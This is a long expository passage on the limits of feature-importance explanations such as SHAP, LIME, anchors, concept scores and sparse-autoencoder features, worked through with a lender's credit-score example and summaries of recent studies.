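The remedy that Caraker and colleagues propose is to give up completeness. An analyst trains M models with different random seeds, averages each feature's mean absolute SHAP value, and reports a tie when the models do not clearly separate two features. To decide whether they do, she computes

Z = |average difference in score| / (standard deviation of the difference / √M)

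and reports a tie if Z is below 1.96. Suppose that across 25 models income scores 0.02 higher than debt on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Then Z = 0.02 / (0.10 / 5) = 1, so she reports a tie. This does not prove that the features are equally important, because with 100 models the same average difference would give Z = 2 and she would rank income first.

The researchers recommend averaging over about 25 models. In one simulation, this reduced the rate of reversals between correlated features from 16–19% to 3–4%. It worked less well for the perimeter and area of cell nuclei, which still reversed 30% of the time. That rate fell to zero with 50 models, but the researchers had trained only 50, so there was probably only one average to compute. This pair would need about 120 models to bring the rate down to 5%, according to their formula.

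The average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, which may differ from what the lender's model does. Averaging Models A and B gives the form and the register equal importance, but if the lender runs Model A, only the form can affect an applicant. Caraker and colleagues also suggest using averaged scores in refusal notices, which would list income and debt-to-income ratio as joint reasons. These notices would change less when the model is retrained, but they could misdescribe the model that refused the applicant. The deployed model's scores are more appropriate for these notices, perhaps with a warning that the reasons might differ under another model.

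### Reading SHAP values as effects in the data

Many researchers treat SHAP values as findings about customers, patients or markets. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) searched more than 700 business papers from 2018 to 2024 and found 150 that used SHAP or LIME to explain a model. They judged that 42% of these clearly used the explanations to draw conclusions about the data, and that another 15% were ambiguous. Typical claims were that a feature has a positive effect on the outcome or matters more than another. About three quarters of the clear cases came from top journals, roughly the same share as in the whole sample, so better journals did not seem to filter them out.

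To test such claims, Ragodos and colleagues simulated 5,000 loan applications with ten features and a known linear rule for approval. They trained a neural network on these data, and it predicted 86% of new decisions correctly. They then compared SHAP and LIME explanations of its predictions with each feature's marginal effect, which is how much the outcome changes when the feature increases by one unit. They checked whether the explanations gave each feature the right sign, ranked the features correctly and identified the most important ones. On 100 test applicants, SHAP did worse than LIME on all three measures.

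John, a simulated applicant, is married and has had no late payments in the past two years. In the true rule, credit score has the largest effect and being married helps slightly. But SHAP ranked late payments first and gave marriage the largest negative value.

Part of this mismatch comes from comparing SHAP values with marginal effects, which are different quantities. The sign of a SHAP value depends on which side of the average the applicant is on. Late payments reduce the chance of approval, but John has fewer than average, so a positive SHAP value is correct for him. Even exact SHAP values for a perfect model would match the sign of the marginal effect only for applicants above the average, about half of them if the feature is symmetrically distributed. LIME has an advantage in this test because its coefficients are meant to be marginal effects.

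Dana's debt likewise had a positive SHAP value, +2, because she owed £1,000 less than average. Dividing each of her SHAP values by her distance from the average recovers the weights in the lender's rule. For debt, this gives +2 / −1 = −2 points per £1,000, and for her address, −15 / −5 = 3 points per year. Ragodos and colleagues recommend this division as the most immediate improvement for anyone who wants marginal effects from SHAP.

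SHAP's division of a prediction among features cannot correct errors in the model. Since John is married and half of the applicants are not, a correct model would give marriage a positive SHAP value. The negative value must therefore come from what the network learned or from SHAP's estimation. As in the Bank of England staff experiment, comparing the SHAP values with the true rule cannot separate these causes.

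Ragodos and colleagues also found that averaging explanations over several accurate models helped, but combining SHAP with LIME did not. No strategy removed the problem entirely. They conclude that researchers should use these explanations to suggest hypotheses and then test them by other means.

### Why neither a high nor a low score settles a causal question

Even a correct marginal effect may not be causal, as the example of the house moves shows. An unrecorded common cause can always explain a high importance score unless the analyst can rule out such causes.

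Low scores are just as inconclusive. If job loss causes default only by reducing income, a model that already uses current income predicts no better with job loss added. Job loss can then score zero, even though preventing job losses would prevent defaults. A model may also not use a cause because another column carries the same information, just as Model B does not use the form.

Fisher and colleagues worked out what model reliance measures when a causal reading is possible. They consider a treatment that each person either receives (T = 1) or does not (T = 0), and a model that has learned the true average outcome for every combination of features. They assume that people with the same recorded features differ in treatment only for reasons unrelated to how they would respond, and that all kinds of people have some chance of receiving it and some chance of not receiving it. If errors are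 squared, then

model reliance = 1 + [Var(T) / V] × Σ [ (average effect)² + variance of the effect between kinds of people ]

Here V is the variance in the outcome that the features cannot explain, and the sum adds the bracket for treated people to the one for untreated people.

Suppose a lender sends payment reminders to randomly chosen borrowers, and the unexplained variation in repayments has a standard deviation of £100. If we measure repayments in units of £100, V is 1.

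| Effect of a reminder on repayments | Borrowers who receive one | Model reliance |
|---|---|---|
| +£200 for everyone | 50% | 3 |
| +£200 for everyone | 10% | 1.72 |
| +£200 for half the age groups, −£200 for the rest | 50% | 3 |

The first two rows describe the same effect, but the score is lower when reminders are rare. In the last row, reminders have no effect on average but score as highly as in the first. If the lender sent reminders to everyone, the model could learn nothing from the column and its reliance would be 1, however well reminders worked. So even under ideal conditions, the score mixes the size of an effect with how common the treatment is and how much the effect varies between people.

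### What causal versions of SHAP add

Causal versions of SHAP use a graph with arrows from causes to effects. Suppose a model's credit score equals income in thousands of pounds. Half of the applicants have a job and earn £35,000 on average, while the others average £25,000. One applicant with a job earns £38,000, so she scores 8 points above the average of 30. Marginal SHAP gives all 8 points to income because the model does not use employment.

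If the graph has an arrow from employment to income, one causal approach always adds employment first. Knowing that she has a job raises the expected score from 30 to 35, so employment gets 5 points and income gets the remaining 3. This is more informative for someone who wants to know where her score came from. But if we reversed the arrow and added income first, income would get all 8 points again. We often cannot tell the arrow's direction from observed data, because different graphs can imply the same pattern of correlations. The analyst needs to know the causal relations in advance. The 5 points would be wrong if, for example, education explained both employment and income.

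Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, object to this fixed order because a cause can never get credit for acting jointly with its effects. Their method, DAG-SHAP, assigns credit to the graph's arrows instead of the features, so it can separate employment's direct influence on the output from its influence through income. They prove that it is the only method with four properties they consider essential. As with Shapley's original theorem, the proof is persuasive only to readers who want those properties, and the result also depends on having the right graph.

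Sun and colleagues say they aim to explain individual predictions, not to estimate causal effects in a population. With the right graph, a causal SHAP value can show how getting a job would change the lender's score, but not whether the job would make the applicant more likely to repay, because the model may have learned the wrong relationship between the features and repayment.

### Importance in the population

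Another approach builds on retraining and measures how much a feature could help the best possible model. *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (Williamson and Feng, 2020) applies Shapley's formula to the highest accuracy that any model could achieve with each set of features. In the lender's records, the best accuracy is 50% with neither column and 80% with one or both, so the form and the register get 15 points each. These scores are the same whether the lender uses Model A or Model B.

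Williamson and Feng avoid training a model on every set of features by sampling sets at random. They train a model on each sampled set, measure its accuracy on separate data, and estimate the scores with a regression. They prove that sampling a number of sets proportional to the number of cases is enough for the estimates to improve as fast as possible with more data. Their confidence intervals account for error from the limited numbers of both cases and sets. Different machine-learning algorithms produced similar scores when used to predict deaths in intensive care.

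The intervals are valid only if the cases are independent draws from the population of interest and the models approach the best possible predictions quickly enough as the data grow. If the models miss an important interaction, an interval can be narrow and still wrong. The scores can help a hospital decide which measurements to collect, because that decision depends on how well the measurements predict outcomes. A lender that wants to reduce defaults needs causal evidence instead, for example from randomly offering some borrowers help when they lose their jobs.

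## Why the features themselves must be understandable

An importance score pairs a feature's name with a number, so the number is useless to a reader who does not understand the feature. If the lender told Dana that "x12" had lowered her score by 15 points, she would not know that x12 was how long she had lived at her address, even if the calculation were correct.

Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) introduced models to experts in five fields and describe the results in *The Need for Interpretable Features*. In child welfare, one of these fields, social workers used a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. The score came from a linear regression with more than 400 features. Analysts usually consider linear regressions easy to interpret, but most of the social workers' confusion came from the features, such as one that read "role of child is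 sibling is FALSE".

### What makes a feature interpretable

Zytek and colleagues found 106 papers that mentioned interpretable features, of which only 30 defined the term. They propose separate properties instead of a single definition, including these:

- Readable: the reader can tell what the feature refers to. "Age" passes and "x12" fails.
- Human-worded: the wording is natural, as in "the child has no siblings" instead of "the child has siblings: FALSE".
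- Understandable: the feature is a real-world quantity that the reader can reason about. Humidity passes, but its logarithm usually fails.
- Meaningful: the reader has reason to believe that the feature is related to the outcome.
- Trackable: the reader can trace the value back to the raw data.
- Simulatable: the reader could recalculate the value. "Test grade over time" fails, because it might be a trend or a difference from the average.

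A feature can be readable without being meaningful. In the child welfare model, having two parents with no recorded date of birth lowered a child's predicted risk. The social workers understood the words, but one expert could not imagine why missing dates would protect a child. Deleting such a feature from the explanation would still be a mistake, because the model uses it and the expert's surprise may be the first sign of a fault in the data.

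An actionable feature is one that somebody can change. Zytek and colleagues leave this property out of their list because it depends on what the feature means. Dana's debt and age are both readable, and both may be meaningful to a lender, but she can change only her debt.

The features that models receive are often much less familiar than debt or age. Many models cannot take a category such as occupation directly, so analysts use one-hot encoding, which gives each occupation its own yes-or-no column. A principal component is a weighted sum of several features, chosen to capture as much of the variation in the data as possible. Language models split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and convert each token into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Zytek and colleagues restrict their properties to tabular data, but we can also try three of them on images and text.

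| Feature | Readable | Meaningful | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income: £28,000 | Yes | Yes, to a lender | Sometimes |
| One-hot column: "occupation is nurse: 0" | Yes, but awkward | Mainly alongside the other occupation columns | Not by itself |
| Principal component: −1.3 | Only with its formula | Rarely | Only through the features in it |
| Pixel: brightness at row 80, column 112 | Yes | No, because it shows an ear in one photo and sky in the next | Yes, but pointlessly |
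| Word token: "not" | Yes | Only with the words around it | Yes, by the writer |
| Embedding dimension: number 412 of 768 | No | No | No |

### How encoding changes a score

*Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* proves that reversibly recoding a feature doesn't change SHAP values, provided that the model's outputs stay the same. Income therefore gets the same SHAP value in pounds, in dollars or as a logarithm.

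Splitting one feature into several columns makes each column a separate player in Shapley's formula. Suppose a model gives a score of 1 to high earners who own their home and 0 to everyone else. Half of all applicants are high earners, and in each income group a third own, a third rent and a third live with family. Tom is a high earner who rents, so he scores 0, compared with an average of 0.167. The model stores housing in two columns, "rents" and "lives with family", and homeowners have a 0 in both. The table gives Tom's marginal SHAP values when the program treats housing as one feature and when it treats the columns separately.

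| | One housing feature | Two housing columns |
|---|---|---|
| Income: high | +0.083 | +0.111 |
| Rents: yes | | −0.389 |
| Lives with family: no | | +0.111 |
| Housing in total | −0.250 | −0.278 |

Even the score for income changes, although the model and Tom are the same in both cases. With separate columns, the calculation also includes an intermediate step where Tom is known not to live with family but not yet known to rent. He could still be a homeowner at that step, so his income still matters. He also gets a positive score for not living with his family, which is correct by the formula but would puzzle anyone reading it in a letter.

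The difference can be much larger. In a simulation with one three-way category and three numerical features, *Accurate Shapley Values* found that adding up the column scores often gave the category's total score the wrong sign. That result is for conditional SHAP, but *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* also calls adding up the scores "a common misconception" for marginal SHAP.

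Even the choice of which category to code as 0 can affect how much credit a feature gets. Some programs treat a feature as unknown by setting it to 0. If "single" is coded as 0, doing this for an applicant who is single changes nothing, so marital status gets no credit, but it can get some for a married applicant. *InstaSHAP* (2025) therefore recommends codes of −1 and 1, or one-hot columns, to people unfamiliar with the problem.

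### Binning age and merging racial categories

Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, measured the effect of such choices using two XGBoost models and US census survey data from Virginia. One model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, using a dataset of 46,144 people and eight features. The other predicted whether people had public health insurance, using a dataset of 25,524 people and 16 features.

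In their main experiments, the researchers sorted ages into bins, retrained the income model on the binned ages and compared the new SHAP values with the old ones. Age became less important as the number of bins decreased. Among people for whom age had been the most important feature, it often fell three to five places, and in some cases its rank changed by as much as 20. Merging White people with Asian or Black people into one category could also reduce the importance of race to almost nothing.

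These results are consistent with SHAP having described the retrained models correctly. A model given only an age range, such as 30 to 40, can make less use of age, and a model trained on data that doesn't distinguish White from Black applicants cannot use that distinction directly. But a reader who sees a low score for race could easily conclude that race makes no difference to the outcome, when an analyst had removed the relevant distinction before training.

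Hwang and colleagues also kept the model fixed and binned age only in the data they gave to SHAP. For one person, sorting ages into 12 bins moved age from first to fifth in the SHAP ranking. A company could use choices like these to make its model's reliance on age or race look smaller than it is.

### Patel's controlled study

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, tested a fixed model more carefully. Patel trained a random forest of 200 trees on a 1994 US census extract to predict incomes above $50,000, froze it, and checked afterwards that no split had changed. For 120 people, Patel replaced each age with the midpoint of its bin before passing it to the forest. The six versions used three, five or ten bins, with either equal widths or roughly equal numbers of people in each bin.

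Patel reran KernelSHAP on the original ages with different random seeds to measure the noise from its random sampling. The score for age typically changed by 0.00036, or 0.036 percentage points of predicted probability.

| Bins for age | Median change in age's SHAP value | Multiple of the noise | Median rank correlation with the original | Predictions that switched class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 0.0215 | 59 | 0.979 | 5.8% |
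| 5, equal width | 0.0033 | 9.1 | 0.993 | 1.7% |
| 10, equal width | 0.0012 | 3.4 | 1.000 | 0.8% |
| 3, equal numbers | 0.0062 | 17 | 0.993 | 1.7% |
| 5, equal numbers | 0.0036 | 9.9 | 0.993 | 3.3% |
| 10, equal numbers | 0.0009 | 2.4 | 1.000 | 0.8% |

The change in SHAP's score for age exceeded the noise in all six versions, partly because the noise was so small. With ten bins, the score moved by about a tenth of a percentage point, too little for most readers to care about. With three equal-width bins, it moved by two percentage points. The ranking of the features barely changed, and for the typical person the top three stayed the same in every version. LIME's score for age moved by more than its noise in only two of the six versions. Measured as shares of the total score, LIME's noise was about five times as large as SHAP's, and its response to binning was 3 to 14 times smaller. Patel's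 experiment could not show why LIME responded less.

### Why binning changes the input too

It is tempting to read these experiments as showing that SHAP explains the same prediction in different ways. Patel proves that this is not what happens. Each of KernelSHAP's test inputs takes its age either from the person or from a background case, so it makes no difference whether the program bins the ages before or after combining the two:

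SHAP(model with a binning step, person, background) = SHAP(model, binned person, binned background)

Patel computed both sides for 12 people, and they were identical. Binning age while keeping the model fixed is therefore the same as explaining the original model's prediction for a person of a different age. With three equal-width bins, everyone under about 41 was treated as 29.2 years old. With three bins of equal numbers of people, the oldest group ran from 44 to 90, and everyone in it was treated as 67.

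Suppose a model adds two points for each year of age, and the average age is 40. A 39-year-old gets a SHAP value of −2. If ages from 20 to 40 are all replaced with 30 and the average stays at 40, that value becomes −20, because the model now receives 30 as the age. A 31-year-old's value changes only from −18 to −20. Binning is irreversible, unlike a conversion from pounds to dollars, so the proof that recoding leaves SHAP values unchanged does not apply.

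### Can both studies be right?

The shifts of up to 20 places came from retrained models, while Patel's main results came from a frozen one. A retrained model can make up for the lost detail in age by relying more on other features. Retraining may also reorder correlated features by chance, which often happens even when the data stay the same. When Patel retrained the forest on binned ages in a side experiment with 60 people, age's share of the total score changed about twice as much as it did with the frozen forest.

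The studies also counted ranks differently. A feature cannot move 20 places in a list of eight, so Hwang and colleagues must have ranked the one-hot columns separately. Most of these columns probably have scores close to zero for any one person, so a small change in age's score can move it past many of them. Patel kept the encoding inside the model and ranked 12 features instead of 106 columns.

Rank correlation can also stay high despite a change that matters. If age falls two places among 12 features and the two it passes each rise by one, the correlation is 1 − 6 × (4 + 1 + 1) / 1,716 = 0.979, which equals the lowest median in Patel's table. If age fell from first place to fifth, the correlation would still be 0.93. Patel's figures are also medians, whereas 20 places was an extreme case.

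None of this fully explains why 12 bins moved age from first to fifth for one person when the model was fixed, since even ten bins made almost no difference to the typical person in Patel's study. The person whose ranking changed may have been unusual, or the XGBoost model may react more sharply than the forest to small differences in age. Patel tested only one feature, one dataset and one forest. Readers who only want a shortlist of a model's main features have less reason to worry about binning than those who compare the sizes of scores, but both should check whether the model was retrained.

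### Scoring several columns as one feature

The simplest remedy for one-hot columns is to treat them as a single player. *groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) applies Shapley's formula to groups of features, making all the features in a group known or unknown together. This also saves time, since five groups form only 32 coalitions, however many features they contain. Jullum and colleagues prove that a group's score equals the sum of its members' scores if the groups are independent and the model adds up a separate effect for each group. Tom's example breaks the second condition, because income and housing interact.

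Grouping is clearly right for one-hot columns, since they started as one feature. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) shows how TreeSHAP can replace all the columns of a group at once, and the software described in *shapr* (2025) accepts a list of groups. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) gets the same result by making the encoding step part of the model, so SHAP works only with the original category and never creates a person with two occupations. Hwang and colleagues instead estimated the total effect of race by adding up the scores of its columns, so some of their totals may be slightly off.

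Features that were separate from the start are harder to group. Jullum and colleagues say there is no gold standard and suggest trying several groupings. A house-price model could have groups for the building, its location and its surroundings. Opposite effects within a group can cancel out. If quiet streets add £20,000 to a price and air pollution subtracts £20,000, "surroundings" scores zero.

The Owen value, which *Dimensions of Power* (2026) recommends for grouped features, addresses this by dividing credit among the groups and then within each one. It splits Tom's −0.25 for housing into −0.375 for renting and +0.125 for not living with family. The total stays correct, but the puzzling positive score returns. A group's score can also measure either the group's total worth or its synergy, which is what its features contribute only in combination, as *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley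 Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (2025) explains. If a model just adds up its features, every group has zero synergy, whatever its total worth.

### Mapping scores back to original quantities

When an analyst has rescaled a feature, the program can print the original value beside the score. Zytek and colleagues also recommend linking calculated features to the raw data, because surgeons found a patient's pulse signal more useful than its average. They suggest showing ages as meaningful stages such as infant, toddler and teenager. This is safe if the label appears only in the explanation, but if the model receives the label instead of the exact age, the scores can change, as they did in Patel's study.

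Principal components are harder to convert. One method divides each component's SHAP value among the original features in proportion to their weights in the component, which *Principal Components for Neural Network Initialization* (2025) describes as approximate. This method can fail badly. Suppose a component equals 0.7 × income + 0.7 × savings, both in standard deviations from the average, and the model's output is ten times the component. An applicant whose income is two standard deviations above average and whose savings are two below has a component of zero. Its SHAP value is also zero, so the method assigns zero to both income and savings. If we make the component's formula part of the model and compute SHAP values for the original features directly, income gets +14 and savings gets −14.

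A lender that buys ready-made components may not have the original features, which it would need in order to score them. *Common Steps in Machine Learning Might Hinder The Explainability Aims in Medicine* (2024) objects to components because they have no units and spread each feature's contribution over several numbers. However, *Transforming Feature Space to Interpret Machine Learning Models* (2021) argues that components can be clearer than dozens of correlated features if an expert chooses them carefully. In its example with 46 features, the model used the original features and only the explanation used components. Training the model on components instead would have lowered accuracy from 0.801 to 0.791.

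Mapping back restores familiar names and units, but cannot make a feature meaningful. The missing dates of birth were already in plain language.

### Regions of images and words in text

*A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) points out that Shapley's formula works at any scale, so an analyst can score whole regions instead of pixels and words instead of tokens. A region is easier to recognise than a pixel, but its score shows only where something matters. If the region around a dog's head scores highly, the model may be responding to the fur, the colour or the shape of the ears.

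Averaging can also give credit to a feature that lowers the complete photo's score. In *Seeing Through Distractions*, Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026) added a red marker to every dog photo and some of the cat photos in a training set, so the marker became a sign of a dog. In a cat photo, such a marker can lower the score for "cat" when the whole animal is visible but lower it less, or even raise it, when most of the photo is hidden. If the marker's effect falls steadily from +2 to −1 as more of the cat appears, its Shapley value is +0.5, even though it lowers the complete photo's score for "cat". Nagarajan and colleagues found that Shapley values often gave such regions more credit than the least core did. The least core is another rule from game theory, designed to give every group of regions at least as much credit as the score that group produces alone. Even with the least core, the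 viewer must still work out what a region shows.

*TokenSHAP* (2024) introduced a method of scoring each token in a language model's prompt. In *TokenShapley*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that scoring whole sentences is too coarse when a user wants to know where a particular name or year in an answer came from. Their token-level method looks for the source in the text supplied to the model, and it was 11–23% more accurate than earlier methods on four benchmarks. But a long text produces too many token scores to read, so they have to be combined again. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) replaces negative token scores with zero before adding them up, which removes the evidence against the answer. Tokens with scores of +4, −3 and +1 then total 5 instead of 2.

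Large groups of features are useful when the question is equally broad. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) scores the tokens of a question and its accompanying image to measure how much a model relies on the wording alone. This comparison does not require interpreting individual tokens. When individual words matter, their scores can be ambiguous. If "Lagos" lowers a CV's score, the model may be reacting to the distance from the office or to the applicant's nationality.

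### Named and learned concepts

Concept scores are meant to answer that kind of question directly. An analyst chooses a concept such as nationality, collects examples with and without it, and finds a direction in the model's internal numbers that separates them. The ConceptShap method then uses Shapley's formula to divide credit among several such directions.

In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) tested ConceptShap and other methods on artificial CVs, medical forum posts and interviews with nurses. They specified which concepts influence which others and had GPT-4o write the texts. They then changed one concept, updated the concepts that depended on it, had GPT-4o rewrite the text, and recorded how the output of the model under study changed. In both comparisons reported for ConceptShap, it found only one of the three most influential concepts. For a model that diagnosed illnesses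 from forum posts, those concepts were light sensitivity, facial pain and dizziness, but ConceptShap's top three were dizziness, nasal congestion and weakness.

The mismatch may arise partly because the benchmark counts a concept's indirect effects through other concepts, while ConceptShap divides credit among the concepts. A method that compared each text with similar ones did best, but it also missed some of the top concepts. None of these methods can find a concept that the analyst has not thought to include.

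Sparse autoencoders avoid this by learning the concepts from the model. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the model's internal numbers as a much longer list in which only a few entries are active at once. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) converts the 768 numbers for each token into 6,144 learned features, of which only eight are active. A person or another language model then names each feature after reading the passages that activate it.

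The names given to features are often wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature named "web development instructions" that responded to the programming language Dart and stayed inactive on texts written to fit its name. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to assess automatically generated descriptions of 16,384 features from Google's Gemma-2-9B. By their judgement, only 45–51% of the features had good descriptions, and most of the rest had no coherent pattern to describe. These percentages are rough, because each expert gave a final label to only about 100 features by hand and a classifier extended their judgements to the others. The classifier's accuracy was much lower on the cases the researchers checked.

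Even an accurate feature name can mislead. One of the experts found a feature that was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "static", but not on "state", which had a separate feature. Each feature's description looked right by itself, but a score for "words beginning with sta" would leave out "state" without any indication that it had.

Learned features can also depend on the random seed used in training. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), features that reappear under different seeds are easier to interpret and more often describe phrases, while unstable ones more often describe fragments of words. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) found that in one common type of autoencoder, a feature that looks interpretable can switch off when someone rewords a text without changing its meaning. Two applicants who say the same thing in different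 words could then get different explanations, even if the model treats them alike.

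## Which part of the data a score describes

A score can mislead readers who don't know which cases it applies to, even if the feature is clearly named. SHAP values and forest importances don't include this information, so readers usually have to guess.

### Coverage and precision

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, proposed a kind of explanation that states its own limits. An anchor is a rule about a few features that almost guarantees the model's decision, whatever values the other features take. Two numbers describe it:

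- precision = the share of cases satisfying the rule that get the same decision as the explained case
- coverage = the share of all cases that satisfy the rule

The lender refused Dana, who had a credit score of 53. One possible anchor for this decision is the rule "income of at most £28,000 and at most one year at the address". Suppose that 50 of 1,000 applicants satisfy this rule and the lender refuses 48 of them. The rule then has a coverage of 5% and a precision of 96%. The two exceptions must owe £500 or less. Adding the condition "owes at least £1,000" raises the precision to 100%, because the highest possible credit score is then 30 + 28 + 3 − 2 = 59. However, the longer rule covers fewer people.

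Ribeiro and colleagues' program starts with an empty rule, which applies to everybody, and adds one condition at a time, testing the candidates on sampled cases. Among rules with a precision of at least 95%, it selects the one that covers the most cases. For a model of Lending Club loans, a FICO credit score of 649 or less was enough to predict a bad loan. For scores between 649 and 699, the rule for a good loan also needed a condition on the amount borrowed.

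SHAP has no equivalent of these numbers. Dana's debt had a SHAP value of +2 compared with the average applicant earning less than £40,000. Anyone else in that income range who owes £4,000 would get the same value, but we know this only because we can read the lender's rule. Someone who owes £4,000 but earns £45,000 would get +1 from the same comparison, although debt has no effect on the credit score at that income. Forest importances also lack these numbers, because they describe the forest as a whole.

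Ribeiro and colleagues compared anchors with LIME, which also gives each feature a weight, on three datasets and three kinds of model. When a simulated user applied one LIME explanation to every new case, it predicted the model's output correctly 66–81% of the time. Anchors were right 93–99.7% of the time, but each applied to only 1–29% of cases on average. The researchers also asked 26 students to predict a model's output after seeing explanations, and to answer only when very confident. After one LIME explanation of an income model, the students answered for 89% of cases and got 68% of those right. After one anchor, they answered for 43% and made no mistakes. But LIME did as well as anchors on data about reoffending, and slightly better on the income data after a second explanation.

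An anchor can also be too narrow to be much use. One man in the income data had a predicted 57% chance of earning more than $50,000, close to the decision boundary. His anchor needed nine conditions, including his age group, race and occupation, so it applied to very few other people. But a reader can at least tell from the length of the rule not to generalise from it.

### Common cases dominate global scores

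Suppose a model estimates the probability that an applicant will repay by adding up the effects of independent features. Feature A is an employee's note on the file. A favourable note adds 0.40 for 1% of applicants, an unfavourable one subtracts 0.40 for another 1%, and the rest have no note. Feature B, whether the person applied online or in a branch, adds 0.05 for half of the applicants and subtracts 0.05 for the other half.

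| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants whose output it moves | 2% | 100% |
| Size of the effect on them | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 0.008 | 0.05 |
| Permutation importance, by squared error | 0.0064 | 0.005 |

On a SHAP bar chart, B's bar is six times as long as A's, although A changes the prediction eight times as much as B does for the applicants it affects. Removing A because of its short bar would hardly change the average prediction, but it would move the predictions for one applicant in fifty by 40 percentage points.

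Which feature ranks higher depends on the score. The last row assumes that the model has learned the true effects, in which case permutation importance is twice the variance of each feature's effect. Squaring gives large effects more weight, so A ranks slightly above B. But if only 1% of the files had a note, A's score would halve to 0.0032 and B would rank higher by this score too. Permutation importance measured by accuracy is less favourable to rare features. Shuffling the notes changes the value for at most 4% of applicants, so accuracy cannot fall by more than four percentage points, however strongly the model relies on the notes. Impurity importance also gives little weight to splits that few cases reach.

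### Features that hardly vary and data that change

In the extreme case, a feature has the same value throughout the data. Shuffling it changes nothing, and its marginal SHAP value is zero for every row, but the model's predictions may still change a lot if the feature takes a different value.

A hiring example in *The Explanation Game* shows how a nearly constant feature can get a low score even when the model depends on it. The model recommends only men who are good lifters. Of the applicants, 50% are men who are good lifters, 40% are men who are not, and 10% are women who are not. For a man who is a good lifter, KernelSHAP gives 0.45 to lifting and only 0.05 to being male, although the model requires both equally. Most of the background cases are male, so setting sex to male rarely changes the output. If the background contained only men, being male would get zero, and an auditor could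 easily conclude that the model does not use sex.

A score can change when the data change, even if the model does not. In the lender's rule, debt matters only for incomes below £40,000. Suppose that debts have a standard deviation of £2,000 and are unrelated to income. If 10% of applicants earn less than £40,000, shuffling debt produces an average squared change of 3.2 in the credit score. If a recession raises that share to 50%, the figure rises to 16. An analyst who compared the two figures might wrongly think the lender had begun to treat debt more harshly.

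Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do not explain without context* that permutation scores can also fall for every feature at once when a model predicts new data badly. They also show that small changes in the data can alter an explanation. They modified a heart disease dataset so that each feature's distribution stayed almost the same and the model's predictions changed by only 0.07 on average. The average prediction had risen steadily with one of the features in the original data, but this trend disappeared in the modified data.

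Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPSHIFT*, address changing data directly, by explaining why a model's average prediction has moved. Their method takes the splits of a decision tree, records what share of cases went each way before and after the change, and uses Shapley's formula to divide the movement among those shares. Suppose a lender's model gives these average chances of approval:

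- income of £40,000 or more: 0.9
- lower income, little debt: 0.6
- lower income, large debt: 0.2

The share of applicants with lower incomes rises from 10% to 50%, and the share of lower-income applicants with large debts rises from 50% to 75%. The average chance of approval therefore falls from 0.85 to 0.60. Changing the income share alone would lower the chance of approval by 0.20, and changing it after the debt share would lower the chance by 0.24. The method averages these two effects, so it attributes −0.22 to income and the remaining −0.03 to debt.

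For a random forest or another complex model, one tree's splits cannot explain the whole change in predictions, so Bewley and colleagues report how much remains unexplained. In their breast cancer example, predicted malignancy fell by 25.3 percentage points between cases reported in January 1989 and later ones. The best of the forest's 100 trees left 0.4% of this drop unexplained, but another left 31.2%. The method shows which groups became more or less common but not whether the model's predictions for them are still accurate, which a lender would also need to know.

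### What one explanation implies for other cases

Readers often use a local score to predict what the model does elsewhere. Somebody who learns that Dana's short time at her address lowered the model's output for her by 15 points may expect a short time at an address to hurt other applicants too. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask when an explanation can support such conclusions.

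They start with F, the set of all functions that the reader thinks the model could be, such as all decision trees. The reader then learns two things, and each can shrink the set:

- F_predict contains the functions in F that give Dana the same output as the real model.
- F_explain contains the functions in F_predict that also give her the same explanation.

An explanation can rule out a few functions and still not be useful. For example, a tree's output is flat except at its splits, so its slope at Dana's values is almost certainly zero. Reporting this slope rules out only trees with a split exactly at one of her values. Moving such a split slightly gives a tree that is not ruled out and has the same outputs for any list of other applicants. Günther and colleagues therefore call an explanation informative only if it restricts the model's outputs on other cases. Suppose we draw n cases at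 random and list every combination of outputs that functions in F_predict could give them. The explanation is informative if, with a probability above zero, functions in F_explain cannot produce all of those combinations.

The theorem for marginal SHAP assumes continuous features, exact SHAP values and a data distribution that leaves no region empty. Under these assumptions, SHAP is completely uninformative for trees of unlimited depth. Whatever SHAP values Dana receives, they don't rule out any outputs that were previously possible for other applicants, no matter how many applicants we draw. If the trees have a known maximum depth, SHAP is informative.

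The proof for trees of unlimited depth depends on which inputs SHAP uses. To compute Dana's values, SHAP runs the model on mixtures of her data and other people's, so each mixture shares at least one exact value with her. Other people's complete records affect her values only through the model's average output. An applicant drawn at random will almost certainly differ from Dana in every continuous feature, even if the difference in income is only a penny. A deep enough tree can isolate that applicant in a tiny leaf and give him any output. None of Dana's mixtures falls in that leaf, and a small adjustment to outputs elsewhere restores the average, so her SHAP values stay the same.

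A tree of depth K has at most 2^K leaves, so it cannot do this indefinitely. A tree of depth two has at most four leaves, and fitting four different outputs uses all of them. No leaves are then left to adjust Dana's SHAP values, so some combinations of outputs are incompatible with her explanation.

The negative result also holds for sums of separate trees that each use one feature. SHAP works especially well on such models, because each value is exactly the feature's effect for this person compared with its average effect. But the value does not show the effect of a slightly different income, and the problem remains for any finite number of explanations. Anchors with precision below 100% are also uninformative for trees of unlimited depth, since the exceptions could be anywhere in the rule's region. A perfect anchor is informative because it fixes the decision for everyone it covers.

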